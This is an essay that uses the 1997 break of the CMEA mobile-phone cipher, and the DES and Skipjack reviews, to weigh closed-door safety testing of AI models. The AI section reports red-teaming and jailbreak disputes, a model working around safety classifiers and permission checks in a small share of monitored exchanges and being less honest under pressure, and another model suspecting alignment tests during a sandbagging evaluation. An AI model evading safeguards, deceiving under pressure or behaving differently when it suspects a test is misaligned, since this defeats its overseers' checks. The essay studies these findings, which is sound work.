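# The breaking of the CMEA cipher and what it implies for closed-door safety evaluation of AI models

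## Ciphers, safety evaluations and what counts as a break

The Cellular Message Encryption Algorithm (CMEA) is a cipher, a method of scrambling messages, that the American telephone industry designed and reviewed in private for its digital mobile phones. In 1997, three outside cryptographers, Wagner, Schneier and Kelsey, broke it. In *Cryptanalysis of the Cellular Message Encryption Algorithm*, they took their result as evidence that ciphers in general need open review. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models also do much of their safety testing in private. CMEA passed private review before outsiders broke it, which raises the question of how far to trust a developer's private tests of an AI model. The answer depends partly on how similar the two kinds of test are.

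### Ciphers and the cost of attacking them

Two people who want to write to each other in secret first agree on a key, a short secret such as a string of random bits. The sender puts the message (the plaintext) and the key into the cipher and gets back the ciphertext, which should mean nothing to an eavesdropper. The receiver reverses the process with the same key. The textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (2023) writes Enc for encryption and Dec for decryption. Any cipher must satisfy Dec(k, Enc(k, m)) = m for every key k and message m.

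That condition has nothing to do with security, since even a "cipher" that leaves every message unchanged satisfies it. Designers can check the condition by running the cipher. Security is a claim about what somebody without the key cannot do, and designers have no comparable way to check it for a practical cipher like CMEA. The evidence for security is mostly a record of people trying and failing to break the cipher.

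What attackers can do depends on the information they have. Some have only the ciphertext they intercept. In a known-plaintext attack, they also have some messages in both original and encrypted form, and use these pairs to read other messages or find the key. Such pairs can be easy to get. Two parties may open every conversation with the same greeting, and a company that encrypts its quarterly earnings will publish them soon afterwards, which gives eavesdroppers a matching pair. The textbook therefore treats resistance to known-plaintext attacks as a minimum for any reasonable cipher. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks the messages and sees their encrypted forms. This gives the attacker more power, but someone has to arrange for the chosen messages to be encrypted. Wagner and colleagues thought known plaintext was much easier to get for CMEA, so they rated their known-plaintext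 attack as far more damaging than their chosen-plaintext one.

Attacks also differ in the resources they need. Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* measures these as data, memory and processing time. Cryptographers often call the processing time the work factor, and usually give it as a number of steps, written as a power of two.

A brute-force attack, which works on almost any cipher, tries every key until one produces a readable message. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the search. CMEA used a 64-bit key, which has 2^64 possible values, or about 18 billion billion, and on average an attacker finds the right key halfway through. At a million steps a second, 2^64 steps take about 585,000 years, while 2^32 steps, or about 4 billion, take about 72 minutes.

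A brute-force search for a 64-bit key is possible with enough machines. In 2002, after years of searching, a network of volunteers called distributed.net found the 64-bit key to a test message encrypted with another cipher, RC5. eWeek's *Distributed.Net Team Deciphers Message Encrypted in RC5-64* reports that they tried 15.8 billion billion keys, about 85% of the total, with processing power roughly equal to 46,000 desktop computers of the day. The 1997 attack on CMEA took between 2^24 and 2^32 steps, or minutes or hours on a single workstation.

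A cipher's key length sets an upper limit on its work factor, but the actual work factor can be much lower. The simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, or roughly 2^88. That is far more than CMEA has, yet people solve substitution ciphers with a pencil. Kerckhoffs explained the method in his 1883 article *La cryptographie militaire*. About one letter in five in French is an E, so the most common sign in the ciphertext probably stands for E, and the rest can be worked out by trial and error. Cryptographers call a system broken when someone shows a way to defeat it with clearly less effort than its designers intended, as letter counting does for the substitution cipher.

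### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, set out six requirements for a military cipher in his article. The second, which became the best-known rule in the field, was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must do no harm if the enemy gets hold of it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put this more bluntly as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

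Kerckhoffs had practical reasons. By the system he meant the tables, code dictionaries and machines that an army must hand out to everyone who sends messages. With enough copies in circulation, the army might lose its secret in any engagement, even if no clerk betrayed it. He mentioned a Spaniard who stole the cipher of Suchet, one of Napoleon's generals, and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns. *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* adds that a short key is easier to hide than a whole program, and much easier to replace after a leak. Phones that used CMEA derived a new key for every call, but the cipher in a handset is harder to replace.

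If a cipher meets the requirement, publishing its design is harmless, at least in theory. The designers assumed that an attacker would know the design, and their estimate of the work factor already allows for it. An owner who says that publication would endanger users is therefore conceding that some of the security may rest on something other than the key.

The words "in theory" matter because publishing a weak cipher that is already in use can help attackers before anyone has replaced it. The requirement also covers only how to design a cipher, not whether to publish it. Kerckhoffs wanted ciphers to meet the requirement and to be public. He urged the French ministry of war to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. He also complained that French scholars were recommending ciphers for use in war that an experienced codebreaker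 could solve within an hour, and he blamed this partly on a lack of serious work on codebreaking. The modern textbook also recommends publication, because people can be more confident in a cipher after many outside experts have studied it and found no weaknesses.

A team can accept the design rule but reject the call to publish. It would then rely on closed review, in which the owner controls who takes part, what they see or what they may say. This puts the team at a disadvantage only if its chosen reviewers miss something outsiders would have found.

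### What AI developers test, and who does the testing

Before a leading AI developer releases a model, it tries to find out what harm the model could do, how well its safeguards (measures to stop it from giving harmful help) hold and how it tends to behave. It usually publishes the results with the model in a long report called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to over 200 pages. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser restrictions for vetted users.

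Tests of dangerous capabilities measure how much the model could help someone with bad intentions. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

Tests of safeguards are meant to show whether that help would reach the person. Some safeguards are behaviors that developers train into the model, such as refusing certain requests. Others are separate programs, called classifiers, that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Developers test safeguards by red-teaming, in which people or other AI systems try to make them fail. An input that gets a model past its safeguards is a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works for most forbidden requests. For its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combined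 internal and external red-teaming with automated attackers, and checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer worked.

Developers also look for tendencies that would be worrying even if the user meant well, such as deceiving people or evading oversight. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the exchanges it examined, and found no long-running strategic deception. But in the card Anthropic also describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and raises its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

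All of these results depend on how hard the testers tried. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When the institute raised the amount of text a model could process during simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words), performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. Such a score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Too little effort makes a model look less dangerous in a capability test and its safeguards look stronger in red-teaming, so both errors make the model seem safer to release. Cipher reviews have the same weakness, because a failure to find an attack means little unless we know who looked and for how long.

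AI testing has a further difficulty, because a model may behave differently when the situation looks like a test, whereas a cipher computes the same function whoever runs it. The evaluation group Apollo Research gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where high scores might lead to restrictions on the model, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples. OpenAI presents the correct answers as reassuring and the reasoning as grounds for caution. That seems right, because good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

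Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its card itself. One advantage of such internal evaluation is that the company can test checkpoints, saved versions of the model from different points in training, including one without any safeguards. In a third-party evaluation, an organisation that the developer does not own does the testing, usually with the developer's permission. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's.

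Bringing in a third party does not by itself make a review open. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers grant deeper access, they typically do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, the scope and the publication of the results. An evaluation on those terms is still a closed review, though a better one than a company "checking their own homework", as the paper puts it.

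An outside attack needs no such agreement, because the owner neither employs nor directs the attackers. The three cryptographers who broke CMEA were outsiders in this sense, and so are the hobbyists and researchers who try to jailbreak a new model on the day it comes out.

### Proving a break

When outsiders break a cipher, they can prove it to anyone by using the key they found to turn a fresh message into readable text. The RC5 volunteers knew they had succeeded because their key turned the ciphertext into the sentence "Some things are better left unread." Wagner and colleagues described their methods in full, and M. Bannert independently implemented the chosen-plaintext attack and reported that it worked. Key length also provides a standard for judging an attack. A sound cipher with a 64-bit key should take close to 2^64 steps to break, so an attack that takes 2^32 steps reduces the work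 by a factor of about 4 billion.

CMEA had failed as a cipher, though people can still argue about the consequences. Wagner and colleagues did not claim to know how easily an eavesdropper could collect the 40 to 80 known plaintexts that their main attack needed, since that depended on details of each phone system.

The failure of an AI safeguard is often a matter of degree. OpenAI reported that, on its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether a safeguard that lets 8.5% of such requests through counts as broken depends on how good the test attacks were, how useful the answers were and whether another layer of protection would have caught them. Refusal rates have no benchmark equivalent to CMEA's 64-bit key. A developer can also raise the refusal rate by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.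 Anthropic accepted that Fable 5.1's classifiers would block some benign uses.

When Anthropic proposed a common way of rating jailbreaks, it noted that some unlock only minor misbehaviour while others make a model much more dangerous, and that there is no agreed framework for describing the difference. The company is working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The framework would score a jailbreak on how much capability an attacker gains, how broad that gain is, how easily somebody could turn the jailbreak into a weapon and how easy it is to discover (Quartz, 2026).

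A dispute in June 2026 showed what happens without such a standard. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced that he had got past its restrictions, and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available in public sources. It argued that getting a model past its own refusals did not count as a jailbreak, because the strongest protections are in separate classifiers. A true jailbreak, it said, would have to get past those and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. That definition is defensible, but it is the developer's own. Anthropic also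 said that a wider review of recent usage had found no case of anyone getting genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards, but people outside the company had no way to check this.

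## How CMEA was designed, reviewed and broken

### A private standard

James Reeds of AT&T Bell Laboratories designed the cipher that became CMEA. The American patent application dates from 13 September 1991, according to its European counterpart, *A cryptosystem for cellular telephony* (1999). In *Cryptosystem for cellular telephony*, Reeds described a "relatively secure" cipher that could easily handle messages of varying length on an 8-bit microcomputer, a very limited kind of processor.

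The phone companies mainly wanted cryptography to stop fraud. Wagner and colleagues explain that most phones of the time broadcast their identity unencrypted, so a thief with a radio receiver could copy it and make calls on someone else's account. The Federal Communications Commission estimated that fraud cost the industry more than $400 million a year.

TR-45, a working group of the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), wrote the standard. The February 1992 version ran to 25 pages. *More on Cellular Encryption Docs* (Young, 1997) lists the contents of the 72-page revision of June 1995. Besides CMEA, that revision included an algorithm called CAVE, which checks whether a phone is genuine and generates keys, and separate methods for protecting speech and data. CMEA encrypts control messages, which include the digits a user presses on the keypad. Those digits can be phone numbers,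 credit card numbers, or PINs for calling cards and voicemail.

Sources disagree about when the committee began its work. The trade journalist Gregson (1997) gives 1993 in *Hackers Claim Flaw in Privacy*. Barlow (1992), a co-founder of the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote in July of that year that the committee had already been working for several years. The 1993 date cannot be right for CMEA, because the standard that specifies it is from 1992, but that date may refer to work on the revision.

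Barlow also reports that in February 1992 a task force of industry representatives met in East Rutherford, New Jersey, recommended an encryption scheme and agreed not to publish it. The majority explained that a published algorithm would be easier to crack, to the point of defeating its purpose. By Kerckhoffs's standard, that was a damaging admission. The majority also said its view was "based on our current understanding of the export requirements", though those requirements had no obvious connection with how easy the algorithm was to crack.

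American law at the time treated strong encryption as a weapon, and a company needed a licence to export it. Gregson reports that the law also limited who could take part in the TIA's work, because the government feared that the technology would leave the country. Phil Karn, an engineer at the phone technology company Qualcomm, told Congress the industry worried that even publishing its ciphers for review might be illegal (Karn (1997), in *Prepared Statement of Philip R Karn Jr*). The law therefore partly constrained the committee's choice of closed review, though some members may have preferred it anyway. Karn thought the industry also wanted to hide the weaknesses of its designs.

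The secrecy had loosened somewhat by early 1997. John Young, who collected documents on phone encryption, asked the TIA for the 1995 revision and promptly received it after signing a non-disclosure agreement. *CMEA Specification*, a page that the three cryptographers' side put online, describes the agreement as little more than a promise not to export the document and an acknowledgement of copyright. Even so, that promise makes it awkward to publish a detailed criticism of the specification, because foreigners can read the criticism too.

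The revision came with test data, which let a manufacturer confirm that its equipment computed the algorithms correctly, though not that they were secure.

### The leak, and a flaw that somebody had already found

In November 1996 someone on the cypherpunks mailing list, a forum on cryptography and privacy, said they had received the 25-page standard "by black bag". The message, *CAVE Query* (1996), gave no source for the document and noted that every page carried a warning about export law. Wagner and colleagues thank an anonymous person for scanning the standard and posting it to the Internet. A January message, *Cellular Encryption Docs* (1997), credited Wagner and another reader with identifying the newer documents that had replaced the standard.

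Wagner, then a graduate student at Berkeley, worked on the cipher with Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey of Counterpane Systems, a small consulting firm in Minneapolis. They did not need to intercept any calls. Schneier told Gregson that he had broken the algorithm by working through the mathematics on an ordinary computer and had "never touched a digital cellular phone."

In their paper's acknowledgements, David Wagner, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey credit Greg Rose with breaking CMEA first. They say they knew of no serious flaw in the cipher until they heard "over the grapevine" that he had found an effective known-plaintext attack. They then looked harder and eventually worked out an attack themselves. They add that Rose was not free to publish his analysis.

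Rose, who worked for Qualcomm, says in *Greg Rose's Cryptographic Stuff* that CMEA broke while he was examining the security of the cellular system as part of his job. He writes that he "wasn't really allowed to talk about it", but doesn't say who or what prevented him. His employer's confidentiality rules are the obvious explanation, but export law or the terms on which Qualcomm held the specification could also have played a part.

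Rose, who worked at a leading phone technology company, found the flaw before outsiders did, but the restrictions on him kept it from the public. The outsiders also knew there was something to find, which reviewers seldom know. But Rose seems to have found the flaw well after the committee adopted the cipher. If the committee's own reviewers had found it in 1992, they could have fixed it before any phones used the cipher.

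### How CMEA scrambles a message

CMEA works on blocks of bytes. A byte is eight bits and can take any value from 0 to 255. Phone systems typically used very short blocks of two to six bytes. The cipher puts each block through three layers.

The first layer moves through the block from left to right and changes each byte by an amount that depends on the key and on the bytes before it, so a change near the start affects everything after it. The second layer, which uses no key, mixes the right half of the block into the left half so that changes also spread from right to left. The third layer is the inverse of the first and also moves from left to right.

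Because of this symmetry, encrypting a message twice with the same key gives back the original, so a phone can use one routine for both encryption and decryption. Wagner and colleagues say that this was apparently a design goal, for reasons unknown. Cost seems a likely reason, since Reeds says that using the same authentication process in the phone and the base station makes the system's design simpler and cheaper.

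The first and third layers get their amounts from a keyed lookup called the T-box. It takes one byte, x, together with the eight bytes of the key, and returns another byte, T(x). Inside, it looks up a value four times in a fixed list of 256 bytes called the CaveTable, and mixes in two bytes of the key before each lookup. It then adds x to the last value it finds:

T(x) = (a value from the CaveTable) + x

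The addition wraps around at 256, as a clock does at 12. The CaveTable is the same in every phone, and anyone with the specification can read it. The key enters the cipher only through the T-box, so an attacker who learns all 256 T-box outputs for a call can decrypt its messages without finding the key.

### What was wrong with it

The most damaging flaw is the uneven distribution of values in the CaveTable. The table has 256 entries, enough to hold every byte value once, but 92 values never appear and others appear as many as four times. This could have arisen without sabotage, since a table filled with random bytes would omit about 94 values on average, and Wagner and colleagues found the CaveTable's distribution consistent with a random one.

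The missing values let an attacker rule out 92 of the 256 possibilities for every T-box output before seeing a single message, because T(x) minus x must be a value from the CaveTable. They also let the attacker test part of a key. An attacker who has learned some T-box outputs can guess two bytes of the key, work backwards through the last lookup and check whether the result is a value in the table. A wrong guess usually fails on one output or another, and the attacker can then discard every key that includes those two bytes. This is far quicker than trying the keys one by one, as an attacker would have to do with a good 64-bit cipher, where an almost correct key produces the same sort of nonsense as a completely wrong one.

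The CaveTable was made for CAVE. According to Wagner and colleagues, the designers reused it in CMEA because they were short of space, although CMEA needed properties that CAVE did not. The 1991 patent gives a different method for the T-box, so the version used in phones differed slightly from the one Reeds had described. Wagner and colleagues blame the mistaken reuse of the table partly on a failure to write down the assumptions behind each component. A note saying that the CaveTable was safe for CAVE but had gaps might have prompted someone to check.

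CMEA had other, less harmful weaknesses. Eight of the key's 64 bits form four pairs, and flipping both bits in any pair leaves the T-box unchanged, so every key has 15 equivalents. This reduces the effective key length to at most 60 bits and makes a brute-force search 16 times faster. That would not be a disaster on its own, but it means the stated key length was wrong.

An eavesdropper can also read one bit of each block without a key, because the last bit of one byte in the ciphertext is always the opposite of the same bit in the plaintext. One bit reveals little about a message, but a cipher should not reveal any of it. Someone with only the specification could have noticed this leak, the duplicate keys and the gaps in the table. That suggests either that no experienced codebreaker studied the final design closely before the committee adopted it, or that the committee did not act on what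 one found.

The phone standards added another weakness. They had each block encrypted separately, so identical blocks looked the same after encryption under the same key, and in some systems each dialled digit had its own block with fixed padding. J. Hillyard pointed out to the three cryptographers that this amounts to a simple substitution cipher on the digits 0 to 9. Pencil-and-paper methods like those Kerckhoffs described might then recover some of the digits, however good the cipher itself was. However, the key changed with every call, which limited how much text an eavesdropper could collect under one key.

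### What the attacks needed

The chosen-plaintext attack needs about 338 messages and very little computation. Finding the first T-box output, T(0), takes about 82 of them on average, because the cipher always uses T(0) on the first byte of a block and the CaveTable leaves only 164 possible values for it. The other 256 messages reveal the rest of the T-box. An attacker might obtain these messages by persuading the victim to call a fake survey line.

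The main attack needs only 40 to 80 known plaintexts and works on the 3-byte blocks that nearly all North American digital systems used for dialled digits. It first narrows down the T-box entries by elimination. The attacker assumes a value for one entry and uses a known plaintext to work out what other entries would have to be. If any of those values are impossible, the assumption was wrong. Each elimination makes others possible, and the gaps in the CaveTable allow the first ones.

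Once the attacker has recovered enough of the T-box from the puzzle, they search for the key, rejecting bad partial guesses along the way. If too many candidates remain, the attacker can split the key in half, work forwards through the T-box with one half and backwards with the other, and look for pairs whose results match in the middle, which takes far less work than searching the whole key. The attack takes 2^24 to 2^32 steps, and the three cryptographers ran it on a 100 MHz Pentium with 40 megabytes of memory. Their methods depend heavily on the gaps in the CaveTable, and they write that the methods would not work if the table were unbiased.

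For 2-byte blocks the attacker needs four known plaintexts. The work rises to between 2^29 and 2^37 steps, or about nine minutes to 38 hours at a million steps a second. Most phone standards avoided blocks this short, but IS-95, the standard for a digital system called CDMA, sometimes used them for dialled digits. The paper calls four known plaintexts "a much more realistic assumption" than 40 to 80. An eavesdropper might get four from a call whose number was already known.

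It is less certain how dangerous these flaws were in practice. The paper's conclusion gives a range of possibilities, from flaws that matter mainly because a sound cipher should not have them to flaws that allow widespread attacks on real phones. Rose took a middle view, which seems a fair reading of the results. He said in the press release that digital phones were still much harder to eavesdrop on casually than analog ones, but that "a determined criminal with technical resources can intercept these systems".

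### The announcement and the industry's reply

The three cryptographers announced the break on 20 March 1997 and published the full paper that summer at CRYPTO '97, a leading cryptography conference. WirelessNOW's *Wireless Security Broken, or Seriously Flawed* (1997) reports that they had broken the cipher more than a month earlier and told the Cellular Telecommunications Industry Association (CTIA), the phone companies' trade group, one day before the announcement. But Markoff's front-page New York Times article, *Code Set Up to Shield Privacy Of Cellular Calls Is Breached* (1997), reports that the industry's engineers had known of the flaw since earlier that year and were meeting to discuss whether they could still fix it.

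The date was also political, because a House subcommittee was holding hearings that day on a bill to relax export controls on encryption. Karn testified there. Counterpane Systems' press release, *Flaw in Cell Phone Encryption Identified; Design Process Blamed* (1997), blamed CMEA's weakness on both closed-door design and "excessive pressure from U.S. military interests". The authors had a cause to promote, which is a reason for caution about their account of why CMEA was weak, but not about the break itself, since anyone with the paper could check it.

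The trade group CTIA responded the same day with *Encryption of Digital Wireless Phones* (1997). It said that the attack did not let anyone listen to conversations, because CMEA protected only numbers punched on the keypad. It described the effect on current users as "virtually none", since about 95% of wireless phones were still analog. It also said that the attack required great expertise, could take hours of computing, and did not help anyone clone phones. CTIA asked Congress for tougher laws, and its president, Thomas Wheeler, wrote to the chairman of the House telecommunications subcommittee proposing a ban on making, selling or owning devices that could intercept or decrypt wireless calls.

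Some of this was correct. The researchers agreed that their work did not affect cloning and that their paper did not cover speech. Markoff's article was less precise about speech, describing a device that could listen in on any nearby digital call, which the attack on CMEA could not do by itself.

Counterpane Systems' *Counterpane's Reply to CTIA* (1997) disputed most of the rest. It argued that speech was no safer than the keypad digits, because cryptographers had pointed out fatal flaws in the voice protection as early as 1992. Nor did it find the small number of digital phones reassuring, since analog phones had even less protection and the point of going digital was to be secure. The researchers did not intend to release their computer code, but said that anyone who understood the paper could write their own. The reply also noted that people listened to analog calls all the time, even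 though this was already illegal.

The CTIA's weakest argument was that "any technology developed by one person can be broken by another" with enough effort. This misses the purpose of a cipher, which is to make the effort impractically large. CMEA's key was as long as the RC5 key that volunteers spent years searching for, but one desktop computer could break CMEA in minutes or hours. The trade group also said that an unbreakable phone would cost too much, drain its battery and take too long to set up calls. Counterpane Systems answered that a digital phone already used more processing power to digitise speech than it would need to encrypt it. If so, the hardware did not force the committee to choose such a weak cipher, even if memory was limited.

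Qualcomm's response is harder to defend. The company said the flaw did not affect voice privacy or cloning protection in CDMA networks, and that changes to those networks and phones were therefore "unnecessary" (Gregson). Yet CDMA was the system in which an attack with four known plaintexts could recover some dialled digits. Qualcomm was right about speech and cloning, but its statement left out dialled digits, which CMEA was supposed to protect.

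### The National Security Agency's role

Many people at the time blamed the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications and makes codes for the government. The agency did play some part. *NSA responds to criticism over weakening cellular crypto* (McCullagh, 1997), a message sent to a mailing list, contains a statement in which the agency acknowledged giving the TIA technical advice on whether the phones could be exported. Export rules also influenced the industry. Barlow quotes the task force citing them as a reason for secrecy, and Wheeler told Markoff that the industry had adopted the weaker privacy technology partly to appease the government and partly because manufacturers wanted a standard that would meet export regulations.

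Several telecommunications officials, whom Markoff does not name, told him that the agency had also pressed the committee to choose a weak algorithm. An earlier New York Times article, summarised in *INV_ade* (1997), reported that government technical experts had discouraged phone companies from using codes that would be difficult to break, and that the companies themselves had decided that real privacy was not a major issue. In its statement, the NSA denied any role in designing or selecting the algorithm.

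Both accounts could be mostly true. A manufacturer that wanted to sell the same phone at home and abroad needed a cipher that could be licensed for export, and advice on what would be approved is a kind of pressure even if the adviser has no part in the design. Barlow, a critic of the agency, looked for a conspiracy in 1992 and found "no proof" of one. He thought none was needed, because some committee members sympathised with the police and the companies did not care much about privacy. Some committee members told him that export licensing had not affected their choice of algorithm.

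The coverage also makes the evidence look broader than it is. WirelessNOW, for example, retold Barlow's story of the New Jersey meeting but changed its date from 1992 to "February of this year", meaning 1997. Much of the technical criticism in Barlow's article is about the scheme for protecting speech rather than CMEA.

Whether the committee meant CMEA to be this weak affects what the case can show about closed review. The review failed if the committee wanted moderate security and believed CMEA provided it, but if it knowingly chose a cipher that anyone with a desktop computer could break, the reviewers missed nothing and the fault lay in their aim. The evidence leans towards a failed review, though export rules may have contributed. Karn, who worked in the industry and blamed export controls more than anything else, said that the ciphers were weak by choice but that the weaknesses had turned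 out to be "even worse than was thought". According to the cryptographers' press release, CMEA's effective key of 24 or 32 bits was considerably shorter than even the weak keys the government allowed for export. Export rules alone would not explain a key that short, but a hurried reuse of the CaveTable would.

Karn also thought that the flaws would have been found sooner if the industry had published the cipher. This is plausible, since the break came within a few months of the leak. But outsiders have many ciphers to choose from, and Rose's tip drew attention to this one.

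### What became of CMEA

The industry promised to fix the problem. Chris Carroll, an engineer at GTE Laboratories who chaired the committee on cellular privacy standards, told Markoff that it was already correcting the flaw and planned to change how it reviewed proposed standards. The TIA's president said talks on strengthening the algorithms had begun. The Associated Press reported that engineers were working on stronger encryption (Cole (1997), in *Cellular Can Be Cracked*).

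Rose told Markoff that fixing the flaw would be "a nightmare", because it meant changing the software in both the phones and the switching equipment that routes calls. People in the United States had already bought nearly a million phones for the new digital personal communications services, and some cellular networks were also converting to digital. Every phone sold since the committee approved the cipher had added to the cost of a fix.

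The installation of keys was another weak point. Rose (1998), in *all-zero keys in cell phones*, reported hearing at an industry seminar that in about 70% of cases the master key, from which a phone derives its other keys, was zero, because the phone company or the manufacturer had no good way of installing a real one. The share ranged from none at some companies to all at others. Random values sent over the air still gave these phones different working keys, but Rose estimated that an attacker who had missed that exchange would have only about 2^32 possibilities to try, which is no more than the upper end of the work for the main attack on CMEA. Even a perfect cipher would have done little to protect these phones, and a review of the algorithm, open or closed, would not have found the problem.

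Phone companies moved to a revised cipher. Qualcomm's *CDMA 1xRTT Security Overview* (2002) describes Enhanced CMEA, which encrypted signalling messages on its newer networks. In *Cryptanalysis of the Improved Cellular Message Encryption Algorithm*, Chardin and Marinier (2008) broke another revision, CMEA-I, with fewer than 850 chosen plaintexts, compared with about 338 for the original. They concluded that the improvements did not stop this kind of attack, and that cryptographers should reconsider the security of CMEA and its variants "from the beginning".

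## Four ways in which a review can be closed

The owner of a system can control a review in four ways, and can use any of them without the others. It can keep the design secret, choose the reviewers, or keep their findings secret. It can also ignore the findings if nobody outside can make it act. Each of these does a different kind of damage and needs a different remedy.

CMEA's review had all four features. The committee kept the design private and controlled who saw it, and Rose could not publish what he found. The committee also did not have to respond to outside criticism, and it seems that it didn't. The best evidence for this is the standard's protection for speech, which combined the digitised voice with a repeating pattern. Wagner and colleagues point out that people had known since 1992 that this was insecure, yet the 1995 revision still specified it. Because the criticism was public,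 secrecy cannot explain why the flaw survived.

A stronger review team would not have helped Rose, because the flaw had already been found. Nobody outside the industry knew about it, so nobody outside could press the industry to fix it or make sure that it did.

Three other American designs had some of these features and lacked others, which helps to show what each one does.

### DES: a public cipher with secret reasons

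*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) recounts that a banking customer asked IBM in the early 1970s for a way to encrypt the messages between cash machines and a central computer. Don Coppersmith was on the IBM team that designed the resulting cipher, DES, with technical advice from the NSA. The National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopted it as a national standard in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design.

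The parts of DES that most needed explaining were its eight S-boxes, tables that each turn six bits into four. They are the only part that simple algebra cannot undo, so the cipher's security depends on them. Many people suspected that the designers had refused to explain their choices because the cipher contained a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let the government read messages.

Coppersmith's explanation is that the designers were hiding a method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, which the tables were meant to resist. The attacker has pairs of messages encrypted that differ in chosen bits, and then follows the difference between them through the cipher. DES mixes in the key with an operation written ⊕, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. For any two inputs a and b and any key k,

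(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

so the key drops out of the difference. The S-boxes then scramble the difference, but unevenly. For one input difference to the first S-box, only eight of the 16 possible output differences ever occur, and one of those occurs for eight of the 32 possible pairs of inputs. An attacker who can link likely differences through all 16 rounds of DES can work out parts of the key.

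The IBM team that designed DES knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and called it the "T attack". They required that no S-box turn an input difference into the same output difference for more than eight of the 32 pairs. A pattern of differences therefore has about a one-in-four chance or less of surviving each S-box it passes through. They also arranged the connections between rounds so that any pattern would have to pass through many S-boxes. As a result, the best differential attack of the early 1990s needed 2^47.2 chosen plaintexts, or about 160 trillion messages. That is less than the 2^56 keys in a brute-force search, but Coppersmith argues that the comparison is misleading because attackers can try keys on their own machines but need a machine that holds the victim's key to encrypt the chosen messages.

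Outside cryptographers took until about 1990 to catch up. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. In 1990 Sean Murphy published the method in an attack on a newer version of FEAL, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon published several papers applying it to DES and other ciphers.

Coppersmith says the designers kept quiet after discussions with the NSA because the method worked against many ciphers and publishing it would have reduced America's lead in cryptography. According to the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard*, Walter Tuchman, another member of the team, recalled that they numbered their documents and locked them in safes at the government's request. Coppersmith acknowledges that he was defending his own work, but anyone can check much of his account by comparing the published tables with the criteria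 he lists. Outsiders had already worked out several of those criteria.

The secrecy did not weaken DES, but it harmed designers elsewhere, who went on building ciphers without knowing about a powerful attack. NTT might have made FEAL stronger if IBM had published in 1974, which for the NSA was a reason to keep the attack secret.

Critics could see that the DES key was short without knowing the design criteria. May's *Cyphernomicon* mentions that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman analysed a brute-force search of DES keys in the mid-1970s, and that Michael Wiener later designed, on paper, a machine that could find a key in days. The standard still kept its 56-bit key. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation won a DES-cracking contest with a machine that cost less than $250,000 to build. The experts working in secret had prepared DES for an attack that the public would not discover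 for another 16 years, but the outsiders were right about its weakness to brute force, the simplest attack.

The critics could not make the government lengthen the key, but users who agreed with them could protect themselves. Some encrypted each message three times with two independent keys, which raises the nominal number of trials in a brute-force search from 2^56 to 2^112. They could do this because the algorithm and the criticism of it were both public.

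### Skipjack: a secret cipher with invited reviewers

In April 1993 the American government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls and data but still let investigators with legal authority listen in. Under this system, called key escrow, two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. At the start of a conversation, the chip would send a Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF) containing an encrypted copy of that conversation's key. The chip's cipher was Skipjack, an NSA design with an 80-bit key, and the government classified it as secret.

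To answer suspicions of a trapdoor, the government offered to show Skipjack to outside experts. Gomes (1993), in *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe*, reports that NIST invited 11 and that six declined. Reviewers had to get a security clearance and agree to report publicly without revealing how the cipher worked. Of the five who accepted, Tuchman had helped to design DES and keep its secrets, and David Maher worked for AT&T, which was preparing to sell a phone encryption device containing the Clipper chip.

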